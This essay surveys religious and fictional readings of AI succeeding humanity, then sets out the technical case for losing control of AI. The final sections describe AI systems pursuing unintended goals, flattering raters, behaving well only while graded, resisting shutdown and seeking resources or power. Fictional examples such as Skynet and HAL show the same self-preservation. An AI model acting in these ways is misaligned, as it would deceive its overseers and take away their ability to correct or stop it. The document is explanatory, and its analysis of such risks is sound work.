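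Geraci's definition of religion makes transhumanism look more like religion than it is. He borrows it from the historian David Chidester, who thinks people practise religion whenever they work out what it means to be human by comparing humans with higher and lower beings. Transhumanists do that, but so does a philosopher who compares people with animals and imagined gods. Fitting such a broad definition shows that transhumanism deals with some of religion's subjects, but not that transhumanists worship anything.

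One idea descends from another only if a chain of people passed it on. According to the abstract of Geraci's 2010 book, these views "borrow from" Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions, and some documents support this. Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. But his parents raised him as a Unitarian, in a tradition that places little emphasis on the end of the world. And in a 2018 blog post for CenSAMM, a centre in the English town of Bedford that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci himself traces Moravec's ideas to Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction writers.

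Earlier cases show more clearly how Christian hopes passed into technological ones. In the nineteenth century the Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead by scientific means, and he influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, in which the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described evolution as a movement towards God. These cases don't show, however, that Moravec got his idea of uploading from Christian hopes.

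Geraci also contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests held rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and where some people in 1928 prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. He argues that religions in which objects can be sacred made it easy for the Japanese to welcome robots, while apocalyptic religion made Westerners dream of escaping into them. Other differences between Japan and the West could also explain the contrast, and Geraci admits that scholars need far more data.

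Hughes (2012) suggests a simpler history, in which people began to imagine radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly. If so, Paul and Kurzweil might resemble each other because both wanted to escape death. The Babylonian hero Gilgamesh sought eternal life long before anyone wrote an apocalypse. A common wish can explain the hope for immortality fairly well, but Geraci's account of descent better explains why the same books also contain a two-stage paradise and a dissolving universe.

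The claim about longing has the least support, because it is about readers. Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but they may not have believed what they read. When he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these predictions before. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Some applicants may have wanted eternal life and others business contacts. A proper test would measure religious longing separately and check whether it predicts belief in machine heirs after controlling for age, education and interest in technology.

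### Ali's objection about race and Islam

In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, the computing scholar Ali (2019) argues that Geraci leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are, and points out that the people who promote Apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. Geraci describes them as wanting a body purified of its humanness. Ali replies that human bodies have skin, which is one of the main features people have used to assign one another to races. A future without bodies might look neutral only to people who already consider themselves the standard human.

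Ali also thinks Geraci neglects Islam. Christian writers on the end of the world often had Muslims in mind. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, who divided history into three ages and expected a last age of the Spirit, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus held views derived from Joachim's and dreamed of taking Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Ali therefore finds it odd that Geraci mentions the Antichrist but never asks whom Christians meant by the term.

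He links talk of existential risk to "White Crisis", the anxiety of white people who feel their dominance slipping. He argues that Europeans once ranked themselves as human and others as less than human. Now that others have claimed full humanity, transhumanists propose to become more than human and leave everyone else merely human. In his view, talk of existential risk helps preserve white power, and the world people fear will end is the one European conquest created.

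Ali says the crisis contributed to transhumanism but did not cause it alone. Even so, his evidence covers who belongs to these movements and how their ideas resemble older ones, not why any of them worry about AI. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in a 2024 warning about extreme AI risks in the journal *Science*, and a wish to preserve white power is an unlikely motive for him. Ali makes a stronger point when he asks who would benefit. If only rich people could afford to upload, the inequalities of the old world would continue in the new one.

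Geraci has accepted some of this criticism. He and Robinson published Ali's article in their symposium and called it a powerful remonstrance. In *Religion among Robots*, he writes that the study of religion "arose as a tool of empire". His later book extract also mentions, though only in one sentence, that apocalyptic thinking spread in medieval Europe especially as Europeans dealt with Muslims.

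### Is the fear of AI a religion?

Geraci wrote mainly about people who welcome machine heirs, but critics have since applied the comparison with apocalyptic religion to people who fear them. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that worry about AI risk had become a cult with all the marks of an end-of-the-world movement. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) makes the argument at greater length and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

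Thelot describes a story in six steps: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue by a higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are flawed, and prophets announce that technology will free people from them. Jobs disappear, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens humanity. Like the Antichrist, it deceives people by seeming kind. Then a few researchers work out how to give it the right goals, and an age of abundance begins.

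The parallel between Christian apocalypse and AI depends on combining the views of two groups who disagree. The ideas of flawed bodies and a coming utopia are from Kurzweil's admirers, while the threat is from people who fear AI. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story, disaster is necessary for paradise to arrive. But most people who campaign against superintelligence think the disaster is unnecessary and want governments or companies to prevent it. Ancient texts can also describe everyone dying. In 4 Ezra, according to notes from St. Mary's University, the world returns to "primeval silence" for seven days and no one is left. God then wakes the dead, whereas Yudkowsky's version has no resurrection.

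The apocalyptic pattern of prophecy, threat to survival and rescue is little help in deciding policy, because a real danger can fit it too. Thelot illustrates the pattern with an approaching asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, as practice for deflecting one headed for Earth. That project fits the same pattern, and the engineers were right to calculate orbits rather than ask whether their fear had ancient roots.

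Scientists have had to judge a theory that resembled a religious belief before. In 1931 the Catholic priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun from a single dense point. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. It did resemble the biblical account, but astronomers settled the matter by finding the radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind. The origin of a belief can be a reason to doubt it if believers offer nothing else in its support, but if they offer an argument, critics have to find the mistake in it.

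The record of failed prophecies is a better objection. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, and Geraci asks in a blog post why anyone should trust the latest visions when none has yet come true. One example is Bedford's Panacea Society, whose money founded CenSAMM. Its members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in the town and that Jesus would return there. The last member died in 2012, still waiting for his return.

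Failed predictions of the apocalypse should make people suspicious of anyone who names a date. They are weaker evidence against arguments about how a machine might behave, because most of the failed prophets relied on scripture or visions. A list of past predictions also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Geraci grants that measured progress in computing is more promising evidence than a dream about the end of the world. He objects that exponential growth can't last, which is true, but it would only have to last until machines overtook people. He was writing in 2018 and used suggested email replies as his example of current AI, and the software has improved a great deal since.

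Some critics who compare fear of AI to religion mean only that the people who hold it behave like a sect, with their own jargon, revered founders and promises to give away a tenth of their income. Singler observed some of this around LessWrong. A group can have these habits and still be right, although the habits may make it harder for members to admit mistakes. The same is true of a company whose staff believe they are building a benevolent superintelligence.

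### The beast, the Antichrist and the Machine

Believers who read AI as part of prophecy usually start from the thirteenth chapter of Revelation. In that chapter, a beast rules the world, and a second beast makes people build an image of it. The second beast gives the image breath so that it can speak, and those who refuse to worship the image are killed. Everyone must carry a mark on the right hand or forehead, and without it nobody can buy or sell. These believers can easily see a talking machine as the image and digital payment as the mark.

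Most historians think the beast and its mark in Revelation refer to the Roman Empire and the worship of its emperors. Modern readers have identified the mark with barcodes, credit cards and implanted chips. The verses fit AI partly because they can be made to fit so many things, which is a reason not to use them as a forecast. They can still frighten people, and a believer who expects the mark may refuse a digital identity card that others find convenient.

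Calling AI an idol is different from calling it the Antichrist. People can worship an idol in any century, and they can stop. The Antichrist appears in the last days and deceives the whole world before Christ defeats him. Neither accusation requires AI to be conscious, and a human Antichrist could use AI as a tool.

Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor and a Christian, reversed the usual fear in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* obtained recordings. Thiel argued that people in earlier centuries would have pictured the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today he would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

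Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could bring about Armageddon. He argues that frightened people will therefore look for someone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In his view, only a world government could stop dangerous research everywhere, and it would have to watch everyone to do so. Thiel has often cited a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers effective global governance and extremely effective policing as protections against deadly inventions, which Thiel reads as a description of the Antichrist's kingdom.

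A secular reader can share the worry about a world government, since nobody could emigrate from a global tyranny and it might last a very long time. But Thiel moves too quickly from a limit on one technology to total control. States have banned chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check, without creating a world government. His argument also gives no reason to think AI is less dangerous. If a machine could escape human control, it would be just as dangerous even if the people trying to stop it wanted too much power. Critics add that Thiel makes money from AI and co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it, just as religious origins don't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

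In *Dark Aeon* (2023), Joe Allen describes transhumanism as a rival religion whose followers want to merge humanity with machines, and in the subtitle he refers to a "war against humanity". Allen studied religion at university and covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's *War Room* broadcasts. He and Geraci read many of the same authors and notice the same spiritual ambition, but Allen treats it as a threat to fight. Although his imagery is apocalyptic, much of his complaint is about earthly matters, such as the power of technology companies and the loss of ordinary human life.

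In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth, who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, uses "the Machine" for a system of money, power and technology that uproots people from nature, tradition and God. He takes seriously the possibility that AI engineers are building a body for an existing spiritual power, which he links to the Antichrist. In this account, a machine could have a mind that nobody programmed. No experiment could test the idea, because any sign of intelligence could come from either a demon or a good program.

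Kingsnorth advises people to set limits on the technology they use or, if they can, to live without most of it. This advice doesn't depend on a belief in demons, and a reader with no religion might follow it to protect her attention or her children. Unlike a safety researcher, Kingsnorth would not feel much better if engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, since an obedient Machine would still uproot people.

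Muslim tradition also has a deceiver, the Dajjal, a one-eyed false messiah who brings a paradise that is really hell. In a 1986 book, the British Muslim writer Ahmad Thomson described the Dajjal as a man still to come, a worldwide social system and an unseen force. Thomson wrote before modern AI, but his system has much in common with Kingsnorth's Machine. Muslims also ask more practical questions about AI. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Singler, discusses "haram LLMs" (haram means forbidden by Islamic law).

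### Objections from human dignity

The Catholic Church has mostly avoided predicting the end of the world. *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), the Vatican's main document on AI, argues that human intelligence belongs to a living person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, while AI performs tasks. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It also says that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and doesn't depend on skill or success.

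The religious belief that every person has the same worth regardless of ability answers the successionists directly. If people's value doesn't depend on intelligence, a machine can't deserve to take their place just by being more intelligent. The argument will persuade few people who reject its religious premise, but many secular people similarly believe that the rights of infants and people with severe brain damage don't depend on their abilities.

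*Antiqua et Nova* warns against idolatry, and says AI may seduce people more easily than the biblical idols, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or seems to. The document refers here to the talking image in Revelation but does not use it to predict when the end times will come. It argues that by worshipping AI, humanity would really be worshipping itself and would end up enslaved to its own work. Some Catholic uses of AI have looked less wary. In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus on a screen in its confessional booth and let visitors talk to it, though it did not hear confessions.

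Pope Leo XIV has kept the emphasis on dignity. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and that AI raised new questions of human dignity, justice and labour. In his January 2026 message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, he wrote about preserving human faces and voices, and warned that chatbots that imitate affection can intrude on people's private lives. He worried more there about machines replacing human company than about machines seizing power.

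American evangelicals, who have produced much of the literature on the mark of the beast, can also be sober about AI. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI. The signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities but denied that it would ever be worth as much as a person. They could therefore accept a technical forecast of superintelligence and still reject the idea that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity.

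Jewish writers can draw on much older stories about artificial men. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, retold a medieval legend that is closer to succession. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scratches out one Hebrew letter, changing the words to "God is dead". He explains that people who admire the new creators will forget the old one, and Jeremiah unmakes him. The danger in the legend comes from human pride and could arise at any time. Geraci and Robinson mention a modern scholar, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who criticises transhumanist promises from a Jewish perspective.

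People with these different reasons can support the same policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bannon, who wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon*. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed, though his signature doesn't commit the Church. The statement gave no theological reasons, so people of any religious belief, or none, could sign it. Just over two weeks earlier, Thiel had finished his lectures about an Antichrist who would halt science.

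## Machines that replace people in fiction

Novels, plays and films have probably introduced more people to the idea of machines succeeding humanity than Moravec's books or lectures on the Antichrist. Writers of such stories have to decide what the machines want, whether they are conscious and how people lose. Many simplify these decisions by having a machine "wake up" and then turn on its makers, as if becoming conscious would make it hostile, though the earliest stories did not do this.

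### Butler's machines and Čapek's robots

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, had written it under the name "Cellarius". He described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which people play the role of natural selection by keeping and improving the useful ones. He concluded that people were building their own successors.

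In his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler imagines machines with calm minds, free of wants, ambition and regret. They come to dominate people, but not because of anything in those minds. People keep improving machines for human benefit, and every day more people spend their lives looking after them. Butler expects humans to end up like horses and dogs, probably well treated, because the machines will need them for reproduction and repair. He calls on his readers to destroy every machine at once, and says that if they can't, their servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke (he finds a rudimentary organ on a tobacco pipe), but "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes much the same process.

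Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) turned the letter into part of a novel. The people of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machines, and the narrator translates the book that persuaded them to do it. Its author points out that a mollusc has very little consciousness, so machines having little now doesn't guarantee that they will have little later. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, and that a spade only lengthens a man's arm. Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines resembles this reply.

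According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, at least three writers in the two decades after 1860 wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what would happen to humanity as a result. In George Eliot's satirical essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and crowd people out without ever becoming conscious. He suspects that consciousness would only slow them down.

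Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers made of flesh and skin, which an island factory sells all over the world. When workers revolt and smash robots, their opponents give the robots guns. Governments then turn robots into soldiers, and women stop having children. The robots' leader, Radius, says he wants "to be master over people", and the robots finally kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

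While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall confesses that he secretly made some robots more sensitive, and Helena, the general manager's wife, admits that she asked him to. She had hoped that robots with souls would understand people and stop hating them. Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that Gall altered only a few hundred, or about one robot in a million. He blames "the number" of robots, and says that demand controlled the output. Gall has already explained that universities petitioned for fewer robots, but shareholders, governments and manufacturers wanted more. Čapek leaves the argument open. Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of Gall's altered robots, but a few hundred rebels could not have conquered the world.

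All three versions of the fear appear in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Domin, the general manager, wants robots to free people from work so that they can become an aristocracy and "maybe more than man". Nana, an old servant, calls the lack of human births a punishment and the end of the world. Busman's explanation involves neither destiny nor God. In the last scene two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

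### Awakenings in the cinema

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film of a novel by D. F. Jones, the machine's motive comes from its designers. The American government gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and takes over the world. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the computer's explanation: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." A Strange Horizons review points out that people start wars, so Colossus has to control people. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, after attempted sabotage Colossus blows up missile sites in both countries, then tries to persuade its inventor that they can live in peace if it stays in charge.

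Colossus's order to prevent war, its missiles and its ability to recognise interference are enough to explain what it does in the plot, without feelings or sentience. Theme Ontology's *Colossus*, an entry in a database of story themes, nevertheless describes the computer as "becoming sentient". The description is understandable because Colossus exceeds its designers' expectations.

*The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel have made Skynet, another defence computer, the usual shorthand for dangerous AI. In the first film, a soldier from the future has heard that Skynet "got smart" and saw all people as a threat. The sequel adds that its operators were frightened when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, and that it fought back. To survive, Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the remaining people, who eventually defeat it.

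The writers give the exact minute of the computer's awakening but never explain why self-awareness should make it want to live. A conscious being could be indifferent to death, and a program with no experiences could resist its operators because it can't complete its task while it is off. The plot would still work without the awakening, provided that the computer controlled the missiles and had a task that a shutdown would interrupt.

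In *The Matrix* (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus says that people celebrated the birth of a machine consciousness, then moves straight to the war without explaining its cause. He doesn't know who struck first. People darkened the sky to cut off solar power, so the machines now farm human bodies for energy and keep their minds in a simulated city. This is biologically absurd, since a body gives out no more energy than its food contains. One program, Agent Smith, hates people and compares them to a plague. The rebels live in a city called Zion and await a prophesied saviour. In an animated prequel from 2003, robots set up their own state and their factories outcompete human ones, so human governments attack and the war begins.

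In films of the 2020s, the machine often starts by following an instruction and becomes self-aware later. In *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer tells a robot doll to protect her orphaned niece from harm, and the doll kills a neighbour and her dog. Near the end it declares itself its own primary user and becomes an ordinary villain. It threatens to replace a parent, not humanity. The *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 are about the Entity, a sentient program that escapes its makers and tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons. In the second film it has human followers who welcome the coming destruction.

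Screenwriters have good reason to have a machine become conscious, since this turns a piece of equipment into a character with a voice and takes only one line of dialogue. But it suggests that the danger begins when a machine starts to feel. Viewers who are sure that no machine ever will could conclude that they have nothing to worry about. That doesn't follow on the technical version of the fear, in which a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything.

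### Cave and Dihal's 300 works

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, mostly in English. They included nonfiction as well as novels and films, so forecasts by engineers count alongside invented plots. They sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope and the fear that goes with it:

- immortality, or a much longer life, and inhumanity, the loss of one's identity;
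- ease, or a life free of work, and obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant;
- gratification, when AI fulfils people's desires, and alienation, when people no longer need one another;
- dominance, or power over others, and uprising, when the AI turns on its owners.

Cave and Dihal connect the two halves of each pair through control. The governments in *R.U.R.* buy robot soldiers to dominate their neighbours, but the soldiers stop obeying and destroy them. Domin's wish for ease has a similar result without any disobedience, since the births stop while the robots are still working as ordered. Succession therefore belongs under both obsolescence and uprising, and the transhumanist version adds the fear of losing one's identity. None of the pairs is about God, and the scheme has no separate place for prophecy and judgment, although both are prominent in many of these stories.

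Nobody has a complete list of stories about AI from which to draw a random sample, so the survey is better evidence of the range of hopes and fears than of how common each one is. Stories also need conflict, so the shortage of novels about helpful software that works properly reflects what readers enjoy rather than what they expect. The Royal Society, which drew on four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, was also concerned about the limits of the familiar stories. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Singler complains that most of them are written by young white men for other young white men.

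A mainly English-language survey also misses whole traditions. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) collects studies of how people around the world picture intelligent machines. Some famous works from outside the English-speaking world don't fit the usual plot. In Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, the hero is a robot child who protects people. In *Golem XIV*, by the Polish author Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a superintelligent computer to plan its wars. The computer loses interest in war, lectures scientists on the limits of human nature and eventually stops talking to them. Golem is conscious and far cleverer than people but doesn't want to take their place, so Lem rejects the link between superiority and conquest that Radius and Sutton both assume.

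A few books can't show that the Japanese or the Poles are less afraid. Tezuka also drew robots that rebel, and plots spread easily between countries. English speakers read *R.U.R.* in translation, and a Tokyo theatre staged it in 1924.

### Robots in the news

Journalists also used these images. Emilia Javorsky, a director of the Future of Life Institute, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days of the institute's AI campaign, all its press coverage featured a Terminator. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* criticizes the use of robot pictures because most of the articles they illustrate are about finding patterns in data. It suggests that the pictures may be part of the reason a quarter of people in the British "Scary Robots" survey defined AI as robots.

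Researchers who counted the pictures found fewer robots than these complaints suggest. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Most showed human figures as the dominant subject, and the pictures mostly matched the text. That study covered all kinds of articles about AI, whereas *Robots and Code*, a smaller case study, looked only at how German quality media illustrated the risks and dangers of AI between January and September 2024. It started from the use of robots, androids and computer code in such stories. Robots may well be concentrated in articles about danger, which Javorsky would notice. Confirming this would require counting the pictures in both kinds of article from the same papers.

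Editors who don't want a picture of a robot can use Better Images of AI, a London organisation that commissions artists and lets anyone reuse their work. An Oxford researcher praised it in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* but said that none of its graphics suited a healthcare client of hers. Software is harder to draw than a robot, which has a face.

Studies of the words journalists use show growing concern about AI. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI was consistently optimistic overall, although worry about loss of control had grown in recent years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the chatbot's release and found that the share with language about danger rose from 37.7 to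 44.8 per cent. That language included words like "risk", "harm" and "safe", so an article promising that a product was safe might count. The paper also notes that journalists increasingly wrote of "AI risks" without saying which.

Larger samples have the same drawback. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) collected 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, with nearly two thirds from the United States. Its search terms included driverless cars, deepfakes and virtual reality, so the collection mixes fears of appearing in a faked video with fears of the end of humanity.

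*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI, describes earlier research that divided the news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. It also cites the scholars Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who warn that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people who make and use them. A journalist who writes that an AI "decided" to reject a loan may, like a screenwriter, be attributing a will to the machine to avoid explaining what somebody built it to do.

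### Fictional evidence and the Terminator

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes the common mistake of treating invented events as evidence. Unlike a war cited by a historian, the events of *The Terminator* never happened. A screenwriter chose them to hold an audience, and another writer could have chosen the opposite. Even people who know the film is fiction may start from its picture of the future and remove the parts they find silly, instead of starting from what they know about computers. Each added detail also makes a story more vivid but less likely, because more things have to come true together.

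The objection also applies to people who laugh at a danger because they have seen it in a film, since a film is not evidence for or against a machine attack.

Many people who warn about AI have tried to distance themselves from *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on every side of the debate were annoyed with journalists for illustrating each article with the Terminator. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper made fun of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks those who avoid the film are wrong about it and are giving up a useful comparison. In this account, the film and the case for worrying about AI share two ideas, that people may build something more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

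skluug is right about Skynet's motive. Skynet attacks because people threaten its survival, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Hatred is more typical of Agent Smith. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), also kills without hatred, because the astronauts plan to disconnect it and it thinks that would endanger the mission. When an interviewer in the film asks whether HAL has real feelings, an astronaut replies that nobody can truthfully say.

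The comparison fits less well in other ways. People in the films have a fair chance against the machines, whereas a superintelligence might leave them none. The essay accepts this and replies that the real danger would be worse than the film. It is less persuasive about gradual disempowerment, which involves no war and no moment that would make anyone look for a machine like the Terminator. The essay also suggests that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so, but this argument is weak, since people also write about things that don't exist, such as vampires.

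Whether the comparison is useful is a separate question. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalls that two asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, appeared while scientists were seeking support for tracking asteroids, and that they got it. But astronomers also had a real collision to show politicians, because they had watched a comet strike Jupiter in 1994, four years before the films. Ord doubted that other causes could repeat their success. Recollections like his can't show whether stories change people's beliefs, but researchers can test this directly.

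The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, is surprised that people don't mention the Terminator more often. He argues that people judge new problems by whatever examples come to mind, and history has very few examples of a technology that nearly ended the world, so they turn to fiction. Experts do the same, as when the investor Ian Hogarth used *Jurassic Park* in a Financial Times essay about the race to build "God-like AI". Drezner's account explains why the films keep coming up, but it doesn't give a reason to trust them. It also suggests that asking people to forget the Terminator won't work unless somebody offers them a better example.

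### Influence between writers and researchers

Butler had taken his idea from a scientist, and another scientist, Alan Turing, later took it up. In a 1951 talk, Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published his own argument about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 and remarked that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Soon afterwards he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

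Marvin Minsky also advised Kubrick. As a teenager he had read "Runaround", the 1942 story in which Isaac Asimov first set out his laws of robotics, and he said he never stopped thinking about how minds might work after that. Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong. Dihal points out in the University of Cambridge article that a 100-page US Navy report refers to the laws, which she finds "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented them as a storytelling device.

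Campaigners now try to influence fiction. The Future of Life Institute has run a contest in which teams imagine good futures with AI, and it helped organise another for television scripts, according to Scientific American. The winning script in the first round was about a town where AI serves everyone equally, until somebody commits a murder.

The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that President Joe Biden had watched the first of the two *Mission: Impossible* films about the Entity while at Camp David, before he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

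## The technical argument for loss of control

Decades before *The Terminator*, researchers argued that people could lose control of machines. They worried that a machine, conscious or not, might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and that nobody would stop it in time.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) gave two reasons to expect machines to take control. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon overtake us. He didn't explain why they would seek control or what they would do with it.

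The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to an explanation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can do more than their makers put into them, contrary to what many people believed, so the makers can't always step in. His example was programs that learned draughts from the record of their own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Machines also worked faster than people, who might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, and so might not know when to switch it off. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall because they can't feel where their limbs are.

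The machines in Wiener's examples do exactly what people asked. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it is not a warning. Good thought the machine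 would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easy to leave out when quoting him, and a page of his quotations on organism.earth stops just before it.

Good's self-improvement loop might also run slowly, because building a better machine may take experiments, factories and years of work as well as intelligence. Some later versions of the argument do not depend on an intelligence explosion.

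### Capability and unintended goals

The modern argument combines Good's idea about capability with Wiener's about purposes. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will become highly capable.
2. Training will give some of them goals that differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People will fail to correct the systems in time.

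A goal here is an outcome that a system plans towards. Having one need not feel like anything.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) explains what "highly capable" has to mean. The systems must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They must also plan using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they could do with more power. Carlsmith thinks nothing in physics rules out such systems. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a computer chip runs about ten million times faster.

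Some people add that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also had no influence on how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

The capability premise concerns how well a system performs. A chess program beats people whether or not what it does counts as real planning, which some philosophers think requires consciousness.

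Unintended goals could arise from the way developers train AI. Developers score a system's behaviour and adjust millions or billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common, rather than writing its goals in directly. If a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings, and customers give high marks to flattery, the assistant learns to flatter because the score is flawed. Even if the ratings measured helpfulness perfectly, the assistant might still learn to please whoever seems to be grading it, which would look the same as helpfulness until the grading stopped.

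Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct a mistake in a system's goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it better at losing, but wouldn't change its goal to winning. A very capable system might understand perfectly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. It could do this without resenting them or feeling anything.

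### Resources and the off switch

Marvin Minsky, who welcomed the idea of machines succeeding humanity, also came up with a well-known example of a harmless task ending badly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes his imagined machine, which is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, because having more computers would help with almost any long calculation, and so would staying switched on.

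Most of the ways to gain power on Carlsmith's list are less dramatic. A system could sell services, invest, steal, lobby officials or spread copies of itself. It might harm humans because they were trying to stop it or competing with it for resources, and it would not need anything like "hatred" to do so.

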